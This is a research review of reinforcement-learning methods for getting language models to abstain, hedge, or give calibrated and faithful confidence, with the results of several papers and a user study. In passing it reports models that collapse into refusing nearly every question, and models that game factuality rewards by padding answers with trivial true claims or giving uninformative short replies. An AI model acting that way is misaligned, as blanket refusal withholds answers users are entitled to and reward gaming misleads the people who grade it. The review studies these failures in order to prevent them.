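The effect appeared in an experiment with a small neural network that navigates mazes. The network earned 1 for reaching the goal, a smaller reward, c, for returning to an easily reached safe square, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. With c at 0.3 or higher, it soon went to the safe square every time. With c at 0.1, it almost stopped using the safe square and made many errors. Only a value of about 0.2, close to the network's initial success rate, produced a mixture of behaviors, and the network then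 stopped improving.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found the same kind of collapse in language models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the probability for the easy ones stayed at 1.000, which showed that the losses on hard questions had taught the model to decline in general.

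Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's corrective force fades along with the reward gradient as the model approaches constant refusal. The collapse is also easy to miss, because the average reward rises from a negative number toward 0, which looks like progress. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began to answer again.

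The same analysis shows a second problem with GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within each group. When answers are rare, a group contains at most one answer among many abstentions. Dividing by the spread then gives an error the same weight whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A penalty of 4.5 should teach the model to answer only when its chance of being correct is above 82%, but here it learns to answer whenever that chance is above 50%. Raising the penalty to make a model more careful may therefore have no effect.

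TruthRL avoided both problems. Its penalty is already 1, so the second problem can't change its threshold. Che and colleagues suggest that answering its training questions also probably didn't score worse than refusing on average. That fits the results with documents, where the untrained Llama model had more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG. It fits less well without documents, where the untrained Qwen model got 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong but still learned to decline selectively. An average loss from answering makes collapse possible, but other conditions also matter, including how closely the model's decisions on different questions are linked.

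Che and colleagues recommend having the model answer every question with a stated confidence during training, and applying the threshold only after training.

### GracefulRL

Arora and colleagues keep the option of declining during training, and change what the training maximizes. The plain reward of 1, c and 0 maximizes P(success) + c × P(fallback), where the fallback is an abstention or another safe action. Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

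(1 - c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

for each problem. "No error" includes both successes and fallbacks. If c is 0, only success counts. As c approaches 1, avoiding errors becomes almost all that matters.

The logarithms prevent the collapse. Suppose c is 0.4 and the model falls back nearly every time. If it raises its chance of success from 1% to 2% by falling back less often, the plain reward increases by only 0.006. Under GracefulRL, the first term increases by 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42, the same as it would for a rise from 40% to 80%. Training therefore no longer stalls at constant fallback, provided that the model sometimes succeeds.

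This objective also allows more guessing than the plain reward. If the model would solve a problem in 60% of attempts and c is 0.75, the plain reward is highest when the model always declines. GracefulRL's objective is highest when the model attempts the problem 62.5% of the time, which produces errors in a quarter of all responses. Above the threshold, both favor always answering, but below it GracefulRL doesn't push the model all the way to declining. When none of the sampled attempts succeeds, the training step pushes only toward the fallback, so hopeless problems are less affected.

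Arora and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each problem ended with one of five instructions about caution, each with its own value of c. The instruction for c = 0 urged the model to attempt an answer even if unsure, and the one for c = 0.8 was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut the larger model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and its successes by only 3.1 percentage points. The model solved at most about 21% of the problems under the optimistic instruction, so under the cautious one it solved at most about 18% and declined at least 73%. This is a large improvement for a user who would otherwise have to check every solution. The cautious instruction beats constant answering if an abstention is worth more than about 4% of a correct answer.

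However, the cautious model still answered too often to maximize its own reward. Its average reward was at most about 0.76 per problem, and it would have received 0.8 by abstaining on every problem. At most two-thirds of its attempted answers were right, below the threshold of four-fifths. Part of this gap may be because AIME problems are harder than many of the training problems, and some of the rest may be because the objective permits guessing.

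The caution carried over to other subjects in AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions in fields such as history and medicine. A score that accounts for both correct and wrongful abstentions rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. A standard instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size scored 0.590.

The method also worked on a task with a series of irreversible decisions. In Minesweeper, a model wins by revealing every safe square and loses if it reveals a mine. Avoiding the mines without finishing counted as the fallback. With c at 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model given no reward for the fallback. The researchers suggest that cautious play kept the board in positions that were easier to win from. A model trained with the plain three-level reward never won or hit a mine. The researchers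 have not tested GracefulRL on coding agents or long tasks, where a suitable fallback may be hard to define.

### An all-or-nothing reward for long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and most long answers mix correct and incorrect ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) defends a stricter rule than the obvious one of rewarding the share of claims that are correct. Its method retrieves web pages about the topic and has another model check whether they contradict the response. The reward is 1 if that model finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any.

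They mainly argue that a model can exploit a graded score by adding irrelevant facts that are easy to verify, or by replacing informative details with general, trivially true statements. Both raise the share of correct claims but make the answer worse. A grader also makes mistakes on individual claims and may score some writing styles higher, so a small difference in score may have nothing to do with accuracy. With an all-or-nothing reward, padding an answer with true statements can't make up for an error.

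They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to compare this all-or-nothing reward with VeriScore, a graded score based on how many claims the retrieved documents support. On biographies, the share of incorrect claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 51.7% with VeriScore. On a second set of long answers, the shares were almost equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. General quality differed more. On AlpacaEval, where an automated judge compares chat responses, the model's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore.

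Using only two reward levels doesn't fully explain this success. Quality still fell when the researchers turned VeriScore into a two-level reward with a cutoff of one half, and it also fell when they used a ten-point factuality rating from the same grader. The success seems to depend both on checking the whole response for contradictions and on giving no partial credit.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. In the earlier score's terms, t is 1, and no answer short of complete certainty can beat an abstention. The reward alone would therefore favor constant refusal. The KL penalty keeps the model answering because it penalizes departures from the original model's habit of giving answers. When this penalty was too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative responses, and the researchers had to triple the penalty to prevent this.

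With a suitable penalty, errors on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model declined 55.2% of the questions. Its accuracy when told to make its best guess stayed about the same (20.2% before and 20.6% after), so it had not lost the knowledge. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed false claims.

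### One doubtful detail in a long answer

Suppose a model can write a biography with ten claims. It is certain of nine and has a 60% chance of being right about the tenth, the year of birth. The table compares four possible responses, assuming the grader makes no mistakes.

| Response | Average all-or-nothing reward | Average share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 0.6 | 0.96 |
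| Nine claims, with no mention of the birth year | 1 | 1 |
| Nine claims, and a note that the birth year is uncertain | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | No claims to score |

The first two rows support Chen and colleagues. Including the doubtful year lowers the reward by 0.4 under the all-or-nothing rule and by only 0.04 under the graded one, so the stricter rule gives a much clearer signal to leave it out. But the stricter rule gives the same reward to a useful biography with a warning, the same biography with an unmentioned gap, and no biography at all. Chen and colleagues report that their model sometimes acknowledges uncertainty about particular facts in long answers, but the reward is no higher for doing this than for leaving those facts out.

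The reward is also the same for a biography with one error as for one with twenty. If every sampled biography contains at least one error, they all earn 0, so the model gets no credit for the most accurate one. And because the grader checks only for contradictions, a false birth year passes if none of the retrieved pages mentions the real one. Such gaps are most likely for obscure people, whose details a model is also more likely to invent.

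With a three-level reward, the biography raises the same problem as the three-part admissions question. If "correct" means that all ten claims are right, a model with a 75% threshold should withhold the whole biography, including the nine claims it is certain of. If the grader accepts the nine-claim version as correct, the model should leave out the year, and the reader again doesn't learn that the model was unsure of it. Right-or-wrong grading is no better, because it usually gives no credit to a response that omits dubious details or expresses uncertainty appropriately, as Kalai and colleagues note.

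The model could also write "probably born in 1950". A grader with three categories has to put this answer in one of them. If it counts a hedged error as an abstention, the model can avoid every penalty by adding "probably" to all its guesses, but if it counts it as an ordinary error, the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues concede that their deliberately simple scheme leaves out hedged answers, and they would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

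## Answering while stating how sure the model is

A three-level reward has no suitable score for an answer like "probably born in 1950". Yona and colleagues make this kind of answer the goal. They propose counting a false statement as a hallucination only if the model makes it without a suitable qualification. A wrong answer with a suitable hedge then counts as a hypothesis for the reader to check. The model can give an answer and state how doubtful it is, instead of having to either answer flatly or decline.

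Changing the definition doesn't make any answer more accurate. If the person was born in 1948, a reader who skips over "probably" still believes the wrong year. The proposal helps only if the hedges show which answers are doubtful and readers act on those hedges.

### One hundred answers at 60% confidence

Yona and colleagues illustrate the benefit with answers in which a model has 60% confidence. Suppose there are 100 such answers and the confidence is well calibrated. If the model can only answer or decline, it either gives 40 wrong answers confidently or withholds 60 right ones, like the earlier model that was 60% sure of everything. Losses of this kind are large at the levels of discrimination that researchers usually measure. If the model instead gives all 100 answers and marks each as uncertain, the reader gets the 60 right ones and a reason to check every answer. Yona and colleagues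 compare this to a doctor whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from hypotheses that still need testing.

A hedge also lets readers decide how likely an answer must be to be right before they use it. Someone at a pub quiz can use an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while a pharmacist checking a dose can ignore an answer that uncertain and look the dose up. A model that can only answer or decline makes that decision for them.

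### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues define a suitable hedge by comparing a model's wording with its behavior. Intrinsic uncertainty is how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Linguistic uncertainty is the doubt in its wording, such as "I am 90% sure" or "I might be mistaken". Faithful uncertainty is agreement between the two. Suppose a model gives 1950 as a birth year six times out of ten and other years otherwise. Answering "1950" would be unfaithful unless the model added a hedge such as "though I'm not sure". If it gives 1950 all ten times, the unhedged answer is faithful, even if the year is wrong.

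Faithfulness applies to each answer separately, whereas calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if 60% of its answers are correct, but it is unfaithful if some of those answers stay the same whenever the question is repeated and others change every time.

The researchers think that this goal is attainable because a faithful output only has to match the model's own state, which the weights already determine. Eliminating errors would require the output to match the world, and a finite set of weights cannot hold every fact about it. A model with an internal confidence of 0.6 only needs to detect that confidence and choose words that fit it, whether or not the 0.6 corresponds to the truth. Developers can measure the model's confidence without an answer key by sampling several answers and comparing them.

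This argument shows that the information exists, but not that a model can use it while writing a single reply. Sampling ten answers takes ten times the computation, and a model has to estimate the result without doing the sampling. Yona and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, expressed their confidence better than other models but hallucinated more. They also acknowledge that leading models are far from the goal and usually sound sure even when their answers vary.

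Faithful hedges also don't flag errors that a model makes consistently. A model that always gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace would be faithful if it stated this without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only adding knowledge can fix them. Their 60% example assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated, so the problem doesn't arise there. If only 30 of the 100 answers were right, the hedges would be just as faithful, but a reader who took them as odds of being correct would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

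They argue that web search doesn't remove the need for this signal, because a model with a search tool still has to judge when its memory is good enough and how much weight to give a search result that contradicts it.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state how likely an answer is to be correct, so their target is the world and they need an answer key. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

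correctness - (q - correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for judging probability forecasts. A right answer at q = 0.6 earns 1 - 0.16 = 0.84, and a wrong one earns -0.36.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 - (1 - q)²] - (1 - p) × q² = 2pq - q² = p² - (q - p)².

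The last term can only reduce the reward, and it is zero when q equals p. The average reward is therefore highest, at p², when the model states the true probability as its confidence. At p = 0.6, a model gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.27 if it states 90%.

The model still earns more for accurate answers because p² rises with p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Choosing an answer with no chance of being right and stating 0% confidence earns 0.

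Damani and colleagues warn that the logarithmic score, another standard penalty, lacks this property, even though it too is lowest when stated confidence equals the true probability. With it, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. The model would earn more by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty for a confident error has an upper limit.

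RLCR does not reward declining to answer, so training can't collapse into constant refusal. It fits Che and colleagues' recommendation to wait until after training to set any threshold.

### How RLCR performed

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so that the model would often have incomplete evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

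| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward and classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
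| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with a right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence was useless for identifying its errors. RLCR fixed much of this without a second model, while lowering accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. The improvement partly carried over to unfamiliar questions, though stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.21).

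On HotpotQA, the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72, but it was poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.36. RLCR's advantage on that test was that its stated confidence more closely matched how often its answers were right.

After RLCR training, the model's stated confidence also varied less when it reached the same answer by different chains of reasoning, and the model less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers. This is some progress toward faithful uncertainty, although the reward depends only on correctness.

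### RL-ARC and confidence in the reasoning

Later experiments found a larger drop in accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained the same Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on six problem sets. It solved 56.9% with a right-or-wrong reward and 54.8% with RLCR. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters dropped from 59.5% to 52.1%. The shape of the reward may partly explain this. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average right-or-wrong reward but raises p² only from 0.01 to 0.04, so RLCR rewards a model less for improving on problems that it rarely solves.

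Lee and Lee have the model state two confidences, one in its answer and one in the reasoning behind it. They keep the RLCR reward but subtract a penalty. When the answer is right, the penalty grows with the squared difference between the two confidences, which discourages high confidence in the answer when confidence in the reasoning is low. When the answer is wrong, the penalty grows with the square of the confidence in the reasoning.

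With this method, the Qwen model solved 56.5% of the mathematics problems, almost as many as with the right-or-wrong reward. Its calibration error fell to 0.18, compared with 0.22 with RLCR. On six sets of other kinds of questions, calibration error was 0.16 with RL-ARC and 0.20 with RLCR. The Llama model recovered more than half of its lost accuracy on mathematics.

Some of the gain in calibration may come from a general push toward lower confidence, because the extra penalty changes which stated confidence gives the highest average reward. If both parts have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, that confidence is 40%. For any positive weights, it is below the true probability unless the model is certain to be right or wrong. This helps an overconfident model but would teach a well-calibrated one to understate its confidence. When Lee and Lee tested the two parts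 separately on the other kinds of question, the penalty on wrong answers produced all of the improvement in calibration error, lowering it to 0.15. The part for right answers left the error at 0.21 but gave the highest accuracy of the RL-ARC versions.

Neither RLCR nor RL-ARC improved discrimination much in this smaller Qwen model. On unfamiliar kinds of question, AUROC was 0.54 for both, barely above chance. A newer Qwen model with 8 billion parameters did better, at 0.66 with RLCR and 0.69 with RL-ARC. The smaller model's confidence levels were roughly right on average but would give a reader almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

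### Training a model to match its own consistency

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use a different reward to train a model to express its uncertainty faithfully. The model attaches a confidence score to each sentence of its response. They reward scores that are close to the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentence, which they estimate from how consistent its sampled responses are. The reward also includes terms for accuracy and ordinary calibration. Without them, a model might earn a high reward by repeating the same answer every time and always sounding certain.

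Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, and the metacognitive feedback comes from a second question. The researchers ask the model to predict how faithful its scores are, and compare the prediction with the measured result. If F is the share of sentences with faithful scores and G is the model's prediction of that share, they calculate

Z = 1 - (G - F)².

If four out of five sentences have faithful scores, F is 0.8. Z is then 1 if the model also predicts 0.8, and 0.75 if it predicts 0.3. When a response is more faithful than the average for its group, the researchers multiply its extra credit for faithfulness by 1 + Z. Training therefore favors faithful responses, especially when the model's prediction is accurate. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no such adjustment, however accurate the prediction.

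Readers may not want a number after every sentence, so in a final step another language model rewrites the response to replace the scores with phrases that express the same confidence, adapted to the audience. Developers can change the style of hedging at this step without retraining the model.

The researchers trained their models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten question sets, including some on mathematics and science. Faithfulness in the table runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that stated confidence matches intrinsic confidence perfectly.

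| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% |
| | Same rewards, no metacognitive feedback | 0.77 | 40% |
| | With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 55% |
| | Same rewards, no metacognitive feedback | 0.51 | 59% |
| | With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% |

The feedback made the most difference to how well the training carried over. Without it, the Qwen model scored 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on HaluEval, a set of questions about hallucination. With it, the model scored above 0.80 on all ten sets. Much larger models did worse, even with a prompt designed to make them hedge faithfully. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, although both answered far more questions correctly than the Qwen model.

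Faithfulness can also rise while a model gets worse at answering. Liu and colleagues had the model rate its own faithfulness on each question, and trained it on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When they trained on randomly chosen questions instead, the Qwen model's faithfulness still rose to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.

### Objections to training models to hedge

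Labels for refusal tuning become outdated during training, and Yona and colleagues raise the same problem for hedges. Pretrained models rarely express doubt, so developers have to teach the wording with examples. But if a model knows a fact, an example that pairs that fact with "I'm not sure" teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem because it scores each response as the model produces it. Damani and colleagues suggest that their model's calibration may have carried over to new subjects partly because the model had to keep up with its own changing accuracy. Fixed examples can still do damage early in training. In Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a short round of fine-tuning on 500 written analyses of uncertainty gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply.

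Later training can also distort the internal confidence that a hedge is supposed to report. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models have well-calibrated internal confidence but become overconfident when trained to follow instructions and please users. If this training leads a model to repeat one answer where it used to give several, its intrinsic uncertainty falls even though it has learned nothing. Its unhedged answers would then be faithful to its internal confidence but less reliable than before. Yona and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

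A model might also learn to hedge in a way that is unconnected to its internal state. For example, it could hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, which would work fairly well on PopQA, where obscure subjects are harder. The results of Liu and colleagues count against such a simple rule. Their models remained faithful on mathematics, where rare names are no guide, and training on any of three other datasets also produced average scores of at least 0.80. A more general cue, such as how difficult a question looks, could still explain part of this. Yona and colleagues want tests that intervene on the model, for instance by planting a concept in its internal activity and checking whether its reports change accordingly. A shortcut is likely to fail on questions where the usual cue is misleading, though how a model arrives at an accurate hedge may not matter to an ordinary reader.

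The hardest objection to answer is that a single number doesn't show why the model is unsure. A model might have 50% confidence in a release date for *Casino Royale* because it learned little about the film, or because two films have that title. In the first case it should look up the date, and in the second it should ask which film the user means. Yona and colleagues agree that a good hedge should identify the source of the doubt, and they list this as an open problem. The training methods make only limited progress on it. RLCR has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, which might mention the second film, but the reward scores only the final number, not the analysis. RL-ARC adds a second number. Liu and colleagues' rewriting step can turn 50% into "possibly", which gives no more information about the cause.

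### How readers respond to refusals and hedges

Developers may hesitate to train models to hedge because users seem to prefer decisive answers. This preference is strong when the alternative is a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with prepared responses from an AI system. One group saw nine correct answers and nine hallucinations. In the other groups, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals, and some of these groups also saw a brief explanation for each refusal, such as "as I found conflicting information".

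On a five-point scale, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals. They rated hallucinations about 0.8 points less accurate than correct answers, so they noticed a difference. But the gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was about 1.9 points, more than twice the gap between correct answers and hallucinations.

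Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 responses, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Participants also rated the system's other answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

These ratings measure satisfaction with answers to questions the researchers chose, and participants lost nothing by accepting a false answer. A patient who acted on a hallucinated dose would presumably rate the answer lower afterwards. But many training methods rely on this kind of immediate human judgment, and a reward model that imitated these participants would score a hallucination above an honest refusal.

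The experiment did not include hedged answers, which might do better than refusals because they still give the user an answer. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced users' confidence in a model and their reliance on it. Relying less on the model helps users when its answer is wrong but hurts them when it is right. The value of hedging therefore depends on how well the hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones. With an AUROC of 0.54, hedges would fall almost at random, and users would doubt right answers nearly as often as wrong ones.

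The wording of a hedge also matters. Human raters preferred Liu and colleagues' hedges to those of a model fine-tuned on simple sentence templates at least 95% of the time for naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit with the context. Both sets of responses contained hedges, so the comparison didn't test whether people would rather have no hedge at all.

Yona and colleagues reply that they don't want hedges in creative writing, where users want invention, and that a hedge in a long answer can apply to just one part. Flagging a single date or line of code shows the reader what to check without making the whole response sound unsure.

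### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of an unsure model

An early version of OpenAI's guidelines, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already listed "express uncertainty" as a default behavior. The 2025 version went further and ranked hedged answers against refusals. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, as described in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

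Taken literally, this value is closer to faithful uncertainty than to RLCR, because a model could satisfy it by accurately reporting its own doubt, even if that doubt was misplaced. OpenAI says it introduced the new structure because models need good judgment in situations that instructions don't address. Instructions will often not cover whether a model should hedge, give a percentage or search the web.

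Anthropic guides its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's values as principles and rules of action, and says the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. On this reading, the October revision widened the difference, if anything. Rules have a practical advantage for training a model to handle doubt, because a grader can check whether a response follows a stated ranking. An appeal to honest character is harder to check, but it can cover a case that no ranking anticipates, such as a reply that is part certain and part guesswork.

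Examples could make rules more useful in such cases. But Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples in OpenAI's guidelines because several considerations point to the same answer, so the examples teach a model little about how to handle difficult cases.

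## Answering the part that is known

A reply that mixes certain claims with guesses is easier to handle if the model decides separately whether to include each claim. Supporters of this approach would have the model withhold only the doubtful claims and still give the rest. Some would also allow a less detailed answer, such as a year instead of a full date, when only the details are uncertain.

### Scoring the admissions question part by part

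In another version of the admissions question, the model has a 95% chance of being right about the degree, 95% about the English score, and now only 20% about the 70% average. If the errors are independent, the whole reply has about an 18% chance of being right. This is below the correctness threshold of 75%, so a model that applies the threshold to the whole reply again declines to answer.

Now suppose each part earns 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error.

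| Reply | Degree | English score | Average | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Answer everything | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| Answer two parts, decline one | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 2.65 |

A model that has to treat all three parts alike should still decline, because declining totals 2.25 and answering totals 2.10. Deciding on each part separately adds another 0.40 and gives the student two answers. These totals don't depend on whether the errors are independent, and adding a fourth doubtful part wouldn't change the right decision on the first three.

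The arithmetic holds only if each part is useful on its own, which isn't always true. If a pharmacy's chatbot states the size of a single dose but declines to state the daily maximum, it may do more harm than if it had declined to state either. Developers would have to group such parts and score them together.

### A pilot study of partly covered questions

Mohammadi's pilot study tested whether models can answer this way when the gap is in the supplied documents. It used five scenarios on subjects such as UK immigration and university admissions, each with a three-part question. For each scenario, Mohammadi wrote six sets of reference material: one for each part alone, one for parts one and two, one for parts one and three, and one for all three. This gave 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times.

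Many of the incomplete sets make it easy to draw an unsupported conclusion. One set includes the facts that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same healthcare entitlement, but omits what the payment buys. A reader could easily conclude that healthcare is then free for the whole family.

A second model judged every part. On an uncovered part, it counted any factual claim as unsupported, even if the claim was true or hedged. For example, "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counted as an unsupported claim.

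When the prompt merely introduced the reference material, Claude made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi added a short instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover, and the rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. With the instruction, Llama withheld answers to only 7% of the covered parts, up from 1%, and Claude withheld none.

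Both models therefore seem quite capable of partial answering, and neither needed extra training for it. But this task is easier than the one in the arithmetic above, because the model only has to compare the question with a short text it is given, rather than estimate how reliable its own memory is. Some of the added claims were probably true, so the 71% and 90% are not error rates.

Most of the remaining failures were answers that overstated the material. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no". "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required score is 6.5, which would mislead someone applying to a programme that requires a higher score. Mohammadi notes that these failures often came from reducing a qualified statement to a yes or no.

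### A year instead of a date

A model may know only part of the answer to a single question. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. On different attempts it gave March 22, May 19 and August 15, always in 1958. The year was right, but all three dates were wrong. Answering "I don't know" would have withheld the correct year. Yona and Geva later helped make the case for faithful uncertainty, but the remedy here is to give only the year rather than change the confidence expressed in a full date.

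Standard tests compare an answer with a single reference, usually the most detailed one, so "1958" would count as wrong. The researchers built a test called GRANOLA that accepts several levels of detail. They started with an existing set of questions about people, places and works, and looked up short descriptions of the entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A language model then used the descriptions to write a list of correct answers to each question, from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. The test has about 12,000 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the new answers were correct, though 6% were trivial and 9% were out of order.

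GRANOLA gives two scores. Accuracy counts a match with any answer on the list. Informativeness gives the answer in position i a weight of

exp(-λ(i - 1)),

where λ sets how fast the credit falls. With λ at 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea would earn 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37. A wrong answer or an abstention earns 0.

To produce coarser answers, the researchers sampled several responses to each question and had a model state what they had in common, or "I don't know" if they shared nothing meaningful. They compared this method with prompts that allowed the model to decline. With Google's PaLM 2-M, both approaches cut errors from 50% of questions to between 35% and 37%. When prompted this way, the model declined about 20% of the questions, and only 5% of the answers were correct but coarse. Combining samples led it to decline 7% and give correct but coarse answers to 20%, so readers got considerably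 more information for a similar number of errors.

The difference was clearest for obscure subjects. As subjects became less popular, accuracy on the most detailed answers dropped steeply, while accuracy counting correct answers at any level of detail leveled off. The model apparently had some information about many people whose exact details it could not produce.

### Training a model to choose its level of detail

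Yona, Aharoni and Geva left training a model to later work. Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained one in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, using the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 famous people. For each fact, they sampled 20 responses and found the most detailed value that at least 16 of them shared. If the responses gave different dates in 1879, the training target became 1879. If no value met that threshold, the target was "I don't know". The targets reflect what the model consistently produces, including its consistent errors.

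Their score depends on how much an answer narrows the possibilities. For dates, they start from a range of 1,000 years. A correct century reduces the range to 100 years, a correct year to one year, and a correct date to one day. On a logarithmic scale where the exact date scores 1, the year scores 0.54 and the century 0.18. A wrong answer loses 1 point at any level, and declining to answer scores 0.

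Suppose a model is 95% sure of the year and 30% sure of the full date. Giving the full date scores 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4 on average, and giving the year scores 0.95 × 0.54 - 0.05, or about 0.46. The full date would score higher on average only if the model were more than about 73% sure of it.

The table shows average scores for dates, with accuracy in brackets. The middle column shows the results when a program cuts every answer from the untrained model down to one level of detail. The researchers chose the level that gave the best result on the test itself, which was the century for the smallest model and the year for the others.

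| Model | Untrained | Best fixed level | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | -0.74 (14%) | 0.03 (87%) | 0.03 (56%) |
| Ministral 3 3B | -0.24 (38%) | 0.15 (75%) | 0.30 (70%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 (61%) | 0.29 (84%) | 0.38 (70%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | -0.03 (50%) | 0.30 (83%) | 0.16 (63%) |

Two of the four models clearly learned something better than always giving the year. Gemma, the largest, did not, and would have scored higher by always giving the year. Results for places were also mixed. On new kinds of questions, all four models gave coarser answers more often when the untrained model had been less confident, which suggests they had learned more than a habit of being vague.

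The training also made Gemma guess more. Ellinger and Groh compared the fine-tuned and untrained models' responses to GRANOLA questions of a kind absent from training. They ranked a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, and they preferred the more detailed of two correct answers. The untrained Gemma won 1,103 comparisons, including 916 in which it declined to answer and the fine-tuned model answered wrongly. A model that learns to look for a claim it can safely make may therefore stop declining when it can't find one.

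### When vagueness is too cheap

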